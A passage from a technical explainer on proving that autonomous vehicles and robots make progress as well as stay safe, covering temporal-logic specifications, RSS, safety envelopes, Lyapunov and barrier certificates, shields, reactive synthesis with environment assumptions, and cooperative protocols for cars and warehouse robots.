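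The later paper also examines whether a duty persists if the car fails to act on it. In Horty's logic, a car that ought eventually to cross, and doesn't cross now, may not have that duty at the next moment, even if crossing is still possible. Letting a good gap pass may leave the car in a situation where the best remaining future no longer includes crossing. The duty always carries over if the car has acted optimally and could not have crossed yet. An engineer who wants the duty to persist after the car's own mistakes has to build that into the values.

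Both papers criticise RSS for making a car responsible only for collisions in which it is involved. A car that brakes repeatedly may make the driver behind brake too, and a third car may then hit that driver. In the logic, declining to refrain from facilitating an accident is equivalent to facilitating it, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS in effect allows a car to facilitate accidents. A duty to make progress would also address some of these cases, because it would count needless braking as a fault even without a collision.

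### Where the numbers come from

The numbers in the crossing rules, such as the five-second gap and the two-second limit for using it, cannot be derived from logic alone, and neither can the list of liveness conditions in the 2018 benchmark by Roohi and colleagues. They call a policy *robustly live* if the cars can follow it without matching a trajectory exactly, but a policy that moves only one car at a time still meets that standard.

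The condition that every car eventually passes every point on the road rules out cars that stay parked forever, but it doesn't limit how long a car can wait. Suppose a car waits one minute at its first intersection and doubles its wait at each one after that. It eventually passes every point, but it waits about a year at the twentieth intersection.

Roohi and colleagues leave such choices to experience or simulation. For the crossing, an engineer could record which gaps human drivers accept. If most drivers reject five-second gaps but accept seven-second ones, a rule requiring the car to take five-second gaps would make it less cautious than most drivers.

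The same kind of comparison can show whether a safety rule is too strict. *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic* (Arechiga, 2019) develops a set of rules that prevent collisions if every road user follows them. It reports preliminary evidence that these rules are no more restrictive than existing guidelines for safe human driving.

Recorded driving can differ from written guidelines. In the motorway recordings, more than a third of the vehicles were closer to the one ahead than the formal rule allows, and fitting the safe distance to those drivers would copy their tailgating. The recordings are a better guide to progress, since nearly all the drivers kept the traffic moving. But a driver who accepts a short gap may be counting on the approaching driver to slow down, so a gap that people use safely may not be safe for a car that has to clear the road without anyone's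 help.

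## How can progress be guaranteed without giving up the safety proof?

If a specification includes a rule such as "enter within two seconds of seeing a gap", the engineer still has to prove that the controller obeys it and gets the car across, and that the car never collides on the way. The engineer can prove progress and safety separately and, by arranging the proofs well, ensure that no later change to the progress part can invalidate the safety part.

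### Three strengths of guarantee

If the ego vehicle is at its stop line and usable gaps keep coming, a proof of progress can have one of three levels of strength.

| Guarantee | What the proof establishes | What still satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress remains possible | From every state that the car can reach, at least one permitted continuation clears the road | A car that lets every gap pass |
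| Progress is enforced | Every permitted continuation eventually clears the road | A car that crosses after a year |
| Progress is enforced within a known time | Every permitted continuation clears the road within T seconds | A car that always takes nearly T seconds |

Even the weakest guarantee is useful. It rules out the car whose 80-metre view is never long enough for its safety rule, because no permitted continuation gets that car across. It also stops a car from driving into a position that it can't leave. Linear temporal logic cannot express this guarantee, because each formula is evaluated on one trace at a time and the guarantee is about which traces exist.

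If progress is possible, a controller can make it nearly certain by choosing its actions at random. For example, a controller that enters each usable gap with 10% probability has a 99% chance of having crossed by the 44th gap. A trained controller that has learned to always wait never crosses, even though it could take the same actions.

### Choosing inside a safety envelope

A *safety envelope* lists the actions that the engineer has proved safe in each state. The safety theorem covers any controller that chooses only from this list, for the same reason that the robot's theorem still held after we removed its option to accelerate.

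The argument doesn't work for progress. Deleting a choice may delete the only trace that reaches the goal, so the engineer has to prove progress again whenever the controller changes. The safety proof stays valid on three conditions:

- The list is never empty. Most envelopes ensure this by always including braking.
- The controller decides often enough. The proofs by Mitsch and colleagues assume a new decision at least every ε seconds.
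- The road behaves as the model allows.

Mitsch and colleagues intended their results for this use, as a "safety net" under any control algorithm. To connect the proof to unverified software, they generate a monitor from the proved model. At every control cycle, the monitor checks whether the model could have produced the change between the previous measurements and the latest ones. If an obstacle exceeds its assumed top speed, for example, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping the robot. A progress proof no longer holds once the monitor is added, because the robot stops whenever the monitor finds a mismatch.

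*SCOPE* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for a drone that flies through an unfamiliar building with a camera fixed to its body. The planner keeps two views of its map. The optimistic view allows travel through unseen space and supplies a route to the goal. The drone may fly only within the certified view, which contains only positions where it has already seen that the whole box around its body, including a margin, is empty.

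When the route leaves certified space, the planner finds the first uncertified point on the route and looks for a viewpoint from which the camera can inspect the space around it. If the drone can't yet reach that viewpoint safely, the planner treats the viewpoint as a new goal. The car that rolls forward to see past a building needs a simpler version of the same procedure.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the drone reaches its goal whenever some finite sequence of certified sensing moves leads there, assuming a bounded space, ideal sensing and an exhaustive search. In simulation, the drone reached the goal in all 100 randomised tasks, but its flown trajectories did not keep perfectly to the envelope and entered uncertified space at a rate slightly above zero.

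### Proving that a robot can arrive

Mitsch and colleagues proved progress for the same wheeled robot whose safety they had verified. They write that a liveness proof has to settle three matters that a safety proof can ignore. The first is how much obstruction the robot must handle, since an obstacle could move in front of every new path it tries. The second is conflicting goals, because no robot can reach a spot that another robot intends to occupy forever. The third is how to define progress, since a robot sometimes has to move away from its goal to reach it.

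They start with a robot alone on a straight lane that must stop inside a region of length 2Δ around a waypoint. The robot approaches the region at no more than a speed V_g, and the region must be long enough for it to react and stop:

V_g·ε + V_g²/2b < 2Δ,

where b is its braking rate. With a reaction time ε of 0.1 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², an approach at 1 m/s needs a region of at least 22.5 centimetres, and an approach at 2 m/s needs 70. If the region is too short, the robot can only stay where it is or overshoot, and both count as failure.

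A safety proof rests on an *invariant*, a condition that every control cycle preserves. A liveness proof needs a *variant*, a measure of the distance still to go that some choice in every cycle reduces. Here the variant is the number n of cycles after which the robot would be in the region at its present speed s:

p + n·ε·s > g − Δ,

where p is the robot's position and g the waypoint. A robot that is 10 metres short of the region and moves at 1 m/s needs just over 100 cycles. If it keeps that speed for one cycle, it needs one cycle fewer, so by induction it can arrive.

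This proves the ⟨α⟩ half of the waypoint theorem, that at least one run enters the region. The [α] half, that no run passes the far end, requires an ordinary safety proof.

At an intersection, the robot also has to avoid one moving obstacle on the crossing road. Once either has passed the crossing point, the robot may choose any acceleration. Before that, it may keep going if it can pass safely in front of the obstacle or behind. For example, a robot 20 metres from the crossing point at 10 m/s arrives in two seconds. An obstacle that travels at 15 m/s and may accelerate at 3 m/s² covers at most 36 metres in that time, so the robot may pass in front if the obstacle is further away than that. If neither option is safe, the robot falls back on the passive-safety rules and can brake to a halt.

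No controller could guarantee a crossing if the obstacle parked on the crossing point, so Mitsch and colleagues assume that the obstacle always moves at a speed of at least V_min. In the proof, the obstacle gets closer to the crossing point in every cycle until it has passed, and then the robot accelerates for one cycle and drives across. With a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and cycles of 0.1 seconds, the robot reaches 0.2 m/s and takes 100 seconds to cover 20 metres. This is enough because the proof only has to show that the robot can arrive.

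Like the waypoint theorem, this one leaves it to the robot to make the right choices.

### From "can" to "always does, by a deadline"

To enforce progress, Mitsch and colleagues took choices away from the robot. In the stricter waypoint model it may brake or stay put at will only when it is inside the region. While it is far from the region it must accelerate as hard as it can. The theorem assumes a deadline T that is longer than the sum of four times:

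T > (V_g − s)/A + (distance to the region)/V_g + V_g/b + ε.

The deadline must exceed the sum of the time to reach the approach speed at acceleration A, the time to cover the distance at that speed, the time to brake, and one reaction time. For a robot at rest 10 metres from the region, with A = 2 m/s², this sum is 10.9 seconds at an approach speed of 1 m/s and 6.6 seconds at 2 m/s. The faster approach saves about four seconds but requires the 70-centimetre region.

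The proof again uses both operators, [α] to show that every run is in the region by the deadline and ⟨α⟩ to show that at least one run exists. Without ⟨α⟩, a model in which the robot had no permitted action would pass, just as the empty model satisfied every claim about all its traces.

At the intersection, the robot must accelerate fully as soon as the obstacle has passed. If the crossing point is 20 metres ahead and the robot accelerates at 2 m/s², it gets there within 4.6 seconds of the obstacle passing, including a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The full deadline also includes the wait for the obstacle. If the obstacle is 60 metres away, the wait is at most 12 seconds when its minimum speed is 5 m/s, but may be two minutes when its minimum speed is 0.5 m/s. The model contains only one obstacle, so the engineer would have to extend the proof to a stream of obstacles for a busy road.

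### Planning backwards from the goal

Hasuo compares the condition in a rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to a *precondition* in a program logic, a formal system for proving what a program achieves. If the precondition holds when the program starts, the result is correct when it ends. In plain RSS, the result counts as correct as long as no collision occurs, no matter where the proper response stops the car.

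Hasuo and colleagues later developed Goal-Aware RSS, in which the response must also bring the car to a goal. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) describe its main example in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*. The ego vehicle has to pull over at a fixed point on the shoulder, two lanes away. Two cars are driving in the lane between, and a third is ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane. If the ego vehicle only keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, it can get trapped in its lane and never reach the shoulder.

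Goal-Aware RSS splits the manoeuvre into stages, each with its own sub-goal, safety condition and proper response.

| Stage | Sub-goal | Safety condition during the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get ready to merge | Match the speed of the front car in the middle lane, at a safe distance from both cars there | Safe distance from the car ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane |
| 2. Change to the middle lane | Be entirely in the middle lane | Safe distance from the cars ahead in both lanes, and no faster than the front car in the middle lane |
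| 3. Change to the shoulder | Be entirely on the shoulder | Safe distance from the front car in the middle lane, and no faster than that car |
| 4. Stop | Stand still exactly at the target | Speed within the limit, comfortable braking only |

The engineer derives the preconditions in reverse order. In stage 4 the car cruises at speed v and then brakes at a comfortable rate b, so it must start the stage at least v²/2b from the target. A car that is 150 metres away at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 metres to stop, so it cruises for 7.5 seconds and then brakes for 5.

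Stage 3 must therefore bring the car onto the shoulder with enough distance left to brake, and its precondition must guarantee this. In general, the precondition of each stage must guarantee that the response stays safe, reaches the sub-goal and establishes the precondition of the next stage. The calculation ends with one condition that the car can check before it starts the sequence. If this condition holds, the whole sequence avoids a collision and ends at the target. The engineer also calculates how long each response lasts, so the arrival time is known.

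The condition may fail at the start. Kobayashi and colleagues use the RSS safe distance without a response time, v_r²/2b − v_f²/2b_max. When both cars travel at 15 m/s, with comfortable braking b of 3 m/s² and emergency braking b_max of 8 m/s², this distance is 23.4 metres. The ego vehicle needs it both in front and behind, so the two cars in the middle lane must be at least 47 metres apart. If they are 40 metres apart and keep the same constant speed, as the model assumes, waiting does not widen the gap. The full method therefore derives a tree of cases, where the engineer can include other plans, such as merging behind both cars.

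The final condition can also leave a loophole when another controller does most of the driving. Goal-Aware RSS is designed for the *Simplex architecture*, in which an unverified advanced controller drives and a decision module switches to a simple, proved baseline controller when the precondition is about to fail. Kobayashi and colleagues model this architecture for stage 4 and show how the switching rule preserves the precondition, which requires the car to be on the shoulder and at least v²/2b before the target.

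A car that has stopped on the shoulder 100 metres short of the target meets this condition, because its braking distance is zero. The advanced controller could therefore keep the car there indefinitely, and the decision module would not intervene. Switching to the baseline controller would not help either, because it cruises at the current speed, which is zero. The architecture as modelled thus keeps the car able to brake in time for the target without making it go there. An engineer could prevent this by requiring a minimum speed or adding a time limit to the switching rule.

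### Functions that certify arrival

For continuous controllers, engineers often prove arrival with a *control Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. At every state, some action must make it fall at a minimum rate:

dV/dt ≤ −cV, with c > 0.

If dV/dt ≤ −cV, then V(t) ≤ V(0)·e^(−ct), so the engineer can calculate when the robot will be within any given distance of the goal. A barrier function h certifies safety through a similar inequality, dh/dt ≥ −γh. The two functions are *compatible* at a state if a single action satisfies both inequalities.

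In the earlier example, a robot starts at (−3, 0), its goal is at (3, 0), and a disc of radius 1 lies between them. Let V be half the squared distance to the goal and let γ be 1 per second. At x = −2, the Lyapunov inequality requires a forward speed of at least 2.5c, and the barrier allows at most 0.75 m/s. Both conditions can hold there if c is at most 0.3 per second. At the edge of the disc, x = −1, the Lyapunov inequality requires a speed of at least 2c and the barrier allows no forward motion, so the two conditions conflict for every positive c. Moving sideways doesn't help, because at that point it does not change V to first order.

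The conflict also extends to nearby points if the robot has a top speed. One degree around the disc from the original point, the robot would have to slide along the edge at 153c, or 15 m/s when c is 0.1. With a top speed of 1 m/s, the conditions conflict within about 15 degrees on either side of that point.

An engineer who relaxes the Lyapunov inequality keeps the safety proof but loses the proof that the robot reaches its goal. This is the usual choice, and it creates the unwanted resting points described earlier. Relaxing the barrier inequality instead would let the robot drive through the disc. Arslan and Atanasov (2026) note in *Control Barrier Corridors* that avoiding the unwanted resting points requires V and h to be compatible, and that the engineer may have to modify one or both.

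### One function for reaching and avoiding

A *reach-avoid certificate* puts both requirements into a single function W, which is never negative. For some threshold β and some rate ε > 0, it meets three conditions:

- W ≤ β at every starting state.
- W > β at every unsafe state.
- Wherever W ≤ β and the robot is not yet at the goal, the controller makes W fall by at least ε per second.

The robot never enters an unsafe state because W can't rise above β, and it reaches the goal within β/ε seconds because W can't fall below zero. This is the strongest of the three guarantees.

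For the disc, W can be the length of the shortest route to the goal that stays outside the disc, and W can be set to a very large value inside it. The route from the start is 6.34 metres long, with two straight pieces of 2.83 metres each and an arc of 0.68 metres. A robot that follows it at 1 m/s reduces W by one metre per second and arrives after 6.34 seconds. On the line behind the disc, the left and right routes are equally long, so the controller needs a fixed rule for choosing a side.

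This certificate also works for the ten-metre wall, where the robot got stuck even after a push. The shortest route round the end of the wall is 11.8 metres long. At the end of the wall, the robot is 6.4 metres from the goal in a straight line, further than the 6 metres at the start, so the distance-based function V doesn't allow this detour, but W does. However, the engineer must know the whole map to calculate W, whereas the barrier filter needs information only about the nearest obstacle.

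A robot that follows a planned route can also choose its goals a little at a time. Arslan and Atanasov consider a controller that steers toward a goal x* with velocity −κ(x − x*). They define the *control barrier corridor* at x as the set of all goals for which this velocity satisfies the barrier inequality. If κ equals the barrier's rate γ, the condition becomes

h(x) + ∇h(x)·(x* − x) ≥ 0.

If h is convex, h(x*) is at least as large as the left side, so h(x*) ≥ 0 and the goal is safe. The same holds for every point on the straight line to x*, so the robot can drive straight to the goal without a filter. The proof fails if γ is twice κ. At (−3, 0), for example, the corridor then extends to x = −0.33, which is inside the disc.

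The robot makes progress by repeatedly picking the furthest point on its route that lies in the current corridor. On a circular route 20 centimetres outside the disc, that point can be up to 32 degrees further around the disc. On a route that touches the disc, that point is the robot's own position, so the robot stops. The route therefore needs some clearance from the disc.

### When the filter and the controller take turns

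A filter that keeps switching on and off can also make a stable system diverge, as it did with the two linked masses. Lawan and colleagues show how to prevent this for linear systems with one constraint, if the constrained quantity and its derivatives determine the whole state.

Suppose a car at position x, moving at speed v, approaches a viewpoint at position 0 and must not pass a line d metres beyond it. The car controls its acceleration u. With both barrier rates set to 1 per second, the filter requires u ≤ d − x − 2v. The controller u = −x − 2v satisfies this with a margin of d, so the filter never intervenes and the car converges to the viewpoint. Lawan and colleagues construct such a controller for every system of this class, but doubling both barrier rates quadruples its response to position errors.

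If the engineer wants to keep a different controller, u = −a₀x − a₁v, Lawan and colleagues provide a test of whether one quadratic Lyapunov function falls in both modes. For this car, the test reduces to

2a₁ > (√a₀ − 1)².

With a₀ = 9, the controller passes if a₁ is greater than 2. A controller with a₁ = 1 is still stable on its own but fails because it damps the motion too weakly. Failing shows only that no certificate of this kind exists, not that the car diverges.

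### Shields with goals

An engineer can compute a shield from a specification that includes liveness goals. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses GR(1) specifications, which have the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, the system guarantees the following". Both the assumptions and the guarantees may include starting conditions, rules about consecutive steps, and goals to be met again and again (written G F). Synthesis takes polynomial time for GR(1) but can take doubly exponential time for full linear temporal logic.

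A standard example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high, but it must stay off when there is methane, which could explode:

- Guarantee 1: G(high water → X pump)
- Guarantee 2: G(methane → X ¬pump)
- Assumption 1: after two consecutive steps of pumping, the water is not high.
- Assumption 2: G(¬high water ∨ ¬methane), so the two hazards never occur together.

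A pump that never runs violates guarantee 1 as soon as the water rises, so doing nothing isn't safe here. A controller that runs the pump only when the water is high satisfies both guarantees, but it is fixed and can't pump early when electricity is cheap.

The shield allows more because it blocks only actions that break a step rule or leave the *winning region*. The synthesis algorithm first computes this region, which is the set of states from which some strategy can still meet all the guarantees, including any recurring goals. With the shield, a learning agent can pump early when electricity is cheap and there is no methane.

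If the specification for the ego vehicle includes G F clear, its shield blocks a turn into a street from which the car could never reach another crossing. The shield does not make the car cross, because a car waiting at the stop line could still cross later. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the shield does not strictly enforce the goals. If the environment meets the assumptions, the agent always has a permitted action and the goals stay achievable from every state it visits. A controller synthesised from the same specification enforces the goals, but it takes away the agent's freedom to pursue other rewards.

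A deadline can add progress to the safety proof because it turns the goal into a safety property, for example "never let three usable gaps pass in a row". A shield computed from this property lets the car wait through two usable gaps, then permits only entering the third. This works only if the car can enter every usable gap safely. Otherwise no strategy meets the specification, and the winning region is empty.

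### Repairing a specification during operation

Every guarantee in this form lapses when an assumption fails. If methane and high water occur together, guarantee 1 requires the pump to run and guarantee 2 forbids it, and the shield's behaviour is undefined. The method that Georgescu and colleagues propose, called RepairRL, handles this in four steps:

1. A monitor detects that an assumption has failed and pauses the agent.
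2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened.
3. The synthesis tool checks whether any controller can meet the old guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment could defeat every controller, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees as well.

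In the mine, step 4 is unavoidable, because no pump can be on and off at once. One possible repair is to require pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. An engineer can see from the new formula that the mine may now flood while methane is present.

Georgescu and colleagues tested the method on the mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, both small, fully simulated worlds. Agents with the adaptive shield complied fully with the specification and earned close to the highest possible reward, while fixed controllers often earned far less. In traffic, an automatic repair might weaken the rule that requires the car to move, and a car that never moved again would still satisfy the safety rules. An engineer should therefore mark which guarantees the program may weaken and review each repair.

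### Goal or certified hold

Sometimes the car can't reach its goal whatever it does. In such cases, a weaker guarantee may be suitable, namely that every run ends either at the goal or in a deliberate, justified stop. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, prove a theorem of this kind for a robot that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed lunar base.

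The robot gets its plans from a foundation model, which may propose something dangerous. In one mission, a power module has failed and the spare listed in the inventory doesn't work. The only good modules are in a unit that is still live, and removing one permanently damages its connector. The robot needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

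Huang and colleagues treat actions differently according to whether the robot can undo them. The robot may take a reversible action on an unverified assumption, because a mistake only wastes time. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every precondition, using the set of measurements that can settle them all with the least effort. It never counts the inventory or the planner's own statements as evidence. A measurement after each action can confirm the effect, refute it or leave it undecided. If the effect is undecided, the robot treats the fact as unknown again.

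They prove that if the measurements are sound, no irreversible action is carried out on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes. If the planner is also complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, every run ends with the goal verified or in a certified hold.

In 21,000 simulated trials with sound observations and 58 runs of the full robot software, the method never carried out a hazardous action. A rule that acts on unverified assumptions carried one out in 7% of the same simulated trials. Verifying only before irreversible actions also saved time. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a rule that verifies before every action. The robot completed 20 of 21 runs with unforeseen or successive faults, while two methods based on procedures written in advance completed none. With so few runs, the true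 completion rate could be as low as 76% at 95% confidence.

Without the completion rate, the theorem would reveal little about usefulness. A robot that declared a hold at the start of every mission would also end every run in either the goal or a hold, unless certification requires evidence that it could not continue. An engineer could build that evidence into the rule for the ego vehicle:

G(wait → (F[0,60] clear ∨ G[0,50] ¬gap)).

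Whenever the car is waiting, it must clear the road within the next minute, unless no usable gap comes in the first 50 seconds. The remaining ten seconds give it time to use a late gap. The car that demands a 500-metre gap would usually break the rule, because it lets shorter usable gaps pass. A car facing an unbroken stream of traffic would satisfy the rule, and its record would show why it had not moved.

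## What if other road users do not let the vehicle through?

The last rule for the crossing excuses a car that faces an unbroken stream of traffic. An engineer may want to prove that the car gets across, not just that it had good reason to wait. No controller can guarantee that on its own, because the drivers on the main road can keep the car waiting forever.

### A game with four states

Computer scientists treat the problem as a game between the controller and its *environment*, which is everything the controller does not control. Here the environment is the traffic on the main road. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) explains that the two players take turns for ever. A specification is *realizable* if the controller has a winning strategy, which is a way of choosing its actions so that the resulting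 trace satisfies the specification whatever the environment does. The drivers need not be hostile, because the opponent in the game represents every sequence of events that the model allows.

The crossing can be reduced to four states:

| State | If the car waits | If the car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed: a vehicle is coming | Traffic chooses Closed or Open | Crash |
| Open: there is a usable gap | Traffic chooses Closed or Open | Across |
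| Across | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| Crash | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

The specification is G ¬collision ∧ F clear, so the car must reach Across and never enter Crash. To find out where the car can force a win, we work backwards:

1. Begin with the set that contains only Across.
2. Add any state from which the car can force its way into the set in one step. From Open, it can go, so Open joins the set.
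3. Try again with the larger set. From Closed, going leads to Crash, and waiting lets the traffic choose Closed again. Closed does not join, and the set stops growing.

A car that starts in Closed therefore cannot force a win, so the specification is unrealizable from there. The traffic wins by choosing Closed every time. A winning strategy for the environment is called a *counterstrategy*. In games of this kind, one of the players always has a winning strategy, so if a specification is unrealizable, a single counterstrategy defeats every controller.

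The specification is still *satisfiable*, because the trace Closed, Open, Across fulfils it, but that trace requires other road users to let the vehicle through. The rule G ¬collision alone is realizable from Closed, because always waiting is a winning strategy.

### Assuming that gaps keep coming

Kress-Gazit and Torfah discuss a program that shares one resource between two processes. It must eventually grant every request, but it must not grant any while an external signal is off. The program cannot meet this specification if the environment sends a request and then leaves the signal off forever. An engineer can repair the specification by weakening the guarantee, so that the program has to grant a request only once the signal comes on, or by assuming that the signal comes on again and again. Kress-Gazit and Torfah note that an environment that never turns the signal on may not be realistic.

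At the crossing, the designer can likewise weaken the guarantee, requiring the car to use a gap if one comes, or add an *environment assumption*, G F gap, which means that gaps keep recurring. With this assumption, a car that waits in Closed and goes in Open always gets across.

The assumption contains no time limit, so a gap that comes after a year satisfies it. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) help to interpret it by proving that a controller can win against an environment that keeps choosing certain moves exactly when it would win with probability 1 against one that picks those moves at random. If the traffic opened a gap with probability one half at every step, the chance that the car was still waiting after ten steps would be 1 in 1,024.

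To prove that the car crosses by a deadline, the engineer needs a stronger assumption, such as a five-second gap in every minute. This assumption is easier to test on a real road but more often false. In the densest traffic considered earlier, with a vehicle every two seconds on average, about 5% of minutes contain no such gap.

The exact wording of the assumption also matters. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a circuit that must eventually grant every request but may not issue a grant in the step after a cancel signal. It is sufficient to assume that the cancel signal is off at some step strictly after the request. Assuming that it is off at the request or some later step is not enough, because the environment could leave it off only at the moment of the request and then cancel forever. For the car, the corresponding mistake would be an assumption that holds even if the only gap is there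 when the car pulls up and closes before it can start.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

An engineer might now write the specification as "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold":

G F gap → (G ¬collision ∧ F clear).

This formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a controller can satisfy it by stopping the gaps from coming. In the four-state game it can do this by driving into the traffic immediately. The wreck blocks the road, so no further gap comes and the formula is true despite the crash.

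Moving the safety rule out of the implication rules this out:

G ¬collision ∧ (G F gap → F clear).

Suppose we add a fifth state, Blocking, in which the car remains stopped with its bonnet sticking out into the main road. Approaching drivers slow down and squeeze past in an unbroken queue without touching it. No gap ever forms, so the car satisfies the new formula too. It makes no more progress than the car that stays behind its line, and it also delays everybody else. A synthesis algorithm may return this controller, since nothing in the formula makes crossing preferable.

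If "gap" means a gap that the car can see, the car can also make the assumption false by stopping too far back to see one.

Chatterjee and colleagues give an abstract example in which a system must keep its output on until an input arrives. The environment may never send the input, so the specification is unrealizable. Assuming that the output eventually comes on makes the specification realizable, but only because the system can falsify that assumption by never turning its output on.

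### Ruling out sabotage, and what it costs

Their remedy is to allow only assumptions that the environment can itself realize. The engineer checks this with the roles reversed: the traffic must have a strategy that makes the assumption true whatever the car does. In the five-state game, G F gap fails this check because the car can block the road. The engineer can replace it with

G F gap ∨ F blocking,

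which means that gaps keep recurring unless the car blocks the road. The traffic can always keep this promise. If the car does block the road, the assumption is true, so the car must still cross to satisfy the specification, and it can't.

This condition also matters for assumptions about individual drivers. Suppose the proof assumes that the driver of an approaching van never hits a car in front. The van from the earlier example needs 29 metres to stop, including its driver's reaction time. If the ego vehicle pulls out 20 metres ahead of it, the driver cannot meet this assumption, but the specification still counts the crash as the driver's failure. The assumption would pass the check if it only required the driver to avoid cars that pull out at least 29 metres ahead.

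The drawback is that the engineer has to think of every way the car could interfere. If the model does not include blocking, the check cannot detect it.

Cooperative and environment-friendly synthesis keep the assumption unchanged and restrict the controller. An environment-friendly controller must never reach a state from which the traffic can no longer fulfil the assumption. A cooperative one must always leave some possible future in which both the assumption and the guarantee hold. Each requirement excludes Blocking. However, such a controller may not exist even when another controller satisfies the plain formula. For example, a car with failing brakes might have nowhere to stop except the edge of the main road, and synthesis would then find no controller.

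An algorithm can also compute the assumption. The method of Chatterjee and colleagues uses only the specification and has two stages:

1. It finds all states from which the two players could succeed by working together. In the four-state game these are Closed, Open and Across. It then forbids any move by the environment that leaves this set. There is none here, because only the car's own decision to go leads to Crash.
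2. It assumes that the environment keeps making each of its remaining moves whenever it repeatedly has the chance. It then drops these requirements one at a time, as long as the controller still wins.

At the crossing, the only move left is the one from Closed to Open, so the algorithm produces the assumption that gaps keep appearing for as long as the car keeps waiting.

The engineer wants the weakest assumption that guarantees progress, but there may be no single weakest one. Suppose a car must choose one of two exits from a car park and cannot switch afterwards. Assuming that gaps in traffic keep coming at the north exit is enough to guarantee that the car can leave, and so is assuming the same of the south exit. The weaker assumption that gaps keep coming at one exit or the other is not enough, because the car might choose the wrong one.

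Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of recurring moves is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Dropping requirements one at a time is faster but may not find the smallest set. The computed assumption can also be hard to read. For the circuit with the cancel signal, they could not express it as a temporal-logic formula and drew it as a state diagram. The method does not use observations of real roads, so someone still has to check that the traffic behaves as assumed.

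### When every vehicle follows the same protocol

If the other vehicles run known software, an engineer can prove that they will make room. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) presents a protocol under which all cars guarantee one another both safety and progress in a simplified city, where they move in time steps on a grid of cells.

The *turn order* determines which car decides first in each step. Among cars travelling in the same direction on the same road, the one further ahead decides first, and those behind react to it. Each car works out the order from its own surroundings, and Cai and colleagues prove that these local orders never contradict one another.

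*Backup braking* keeps the cars safe. At every step, each car must be able to brake as hard as possible to a stop without hitting anything. A car may not make a move that takes this option away from itself or any other car.

*Conflict resolution* deals with lane changes. A car that wants to move into another's path sends it a request, and the car with more tokens gets priority. Identification numbers break ties. Each car gains a token for every step without progress toward its goal and loses all its tokens when it makes progress. A car may not send a request if the other car could not make enough room even by braking fully.

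The token rule prevents a car from losing indefinitely. In a fixed group, each rival can win against the waiting car at most once, because the rival's count returns to zero after it wins, while the waiting car's count keeps growing. A similar rule would have settled a stand-off like the one in Miami Beach, if the two cars really were waiting for each other.

The safety theorem states that if every car starts with a safe backup plan and follows the protocol, no two cars ever collide. The proof shows that cars with safe backup plans at one step also have them at the next. Cai and colleagues point out that cars that all stopped forever would also satisfy the theorem.

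Their liveness theorem therefore states that every car eventually reaches its destination, but only in sparse traffic. If the cars around a city block fill every cell, each waits for the one ahead and nobody can move. The theorem excludes this by requiring

N < M − 1,

where N is the number of cars in the whole network and M is the number of cells in its smallest loop, not counting intersections. If the smallest block has 40 such cells, there may be at most 38 cars. This limit stays the same if the city grows to a thousand blocks, because it depends only on the smallest one. Cai and colleagues call the condition conservative.

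The theorems also assume that communication never fails, that roads have at most two lanes in each direction, and that traffic lights control every intersection. The ego vehicle's crossing has no lights, so the theorems do not cover it.

Cai and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 250 steps on each of three maps. No cars collided or got into a deadlock, even though there were more cars than the liveness theorem allows. On average, 77% of the cars reached their destinations on a straight road, and 36% and 43% did on two city grids. These percentages don't contradict the theorem, because new cars kept appearing during each run and the theorem sets no deadline.

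### A warehouse and a conflict zone

*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar proof for a warehouse planner. Coding agents, language models that write and test software, developed the planner under human direction. The planner first chooses parking positions that robots can occupy without touching one another, and there must be more positions than robots. It approves a movement only if the movement is collision-free and a plan still exists to return all the robots to parking positions.

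Usually the planner routes robots by rules of thumb. If one goal has been the oldest unfinished goal for longer than a set time, it does the following:

1. It pauses normal routing and lets current movements finish.
2. It brings all the robots back to parking positions.
3. It moves the robot with the oldest goal toward that goal, shifting others into vacant positions as in a sliding puzzle.
4. It lets the robot complete the goal.

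Eder and colleagues prove that no robots collide and that every goal is completed in finite time unless the dispatcher withdraws or replaces it. New goals join the back of the queue, so with 65 robots at most 64 older goals can come first. The theorem assumes that every movement eventually finishes and that each robot can reach its goal from a parking position without disturbing the others. The second assumption fails at 16 storage points in one warehouse and five in another unless one or two extra positions stay empty. Eder and colleagues explain how to extend the argument to those points.

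The development history shows that a system can guarantee eventual progress and still get very little done. The first version enforced the guarantee so rigidly that robots moved almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. Throughput rose to about 350 orders an hour after the agents allowed simultaneous movements. The final version completed 775 an hour in simulation, compared with 488 for a warehouse company's own tuned planner on the same map. The proof assumes that the program carries out its safety checks correctly, and Eder and colleagues acknowledge that code written this way is hard to audit.

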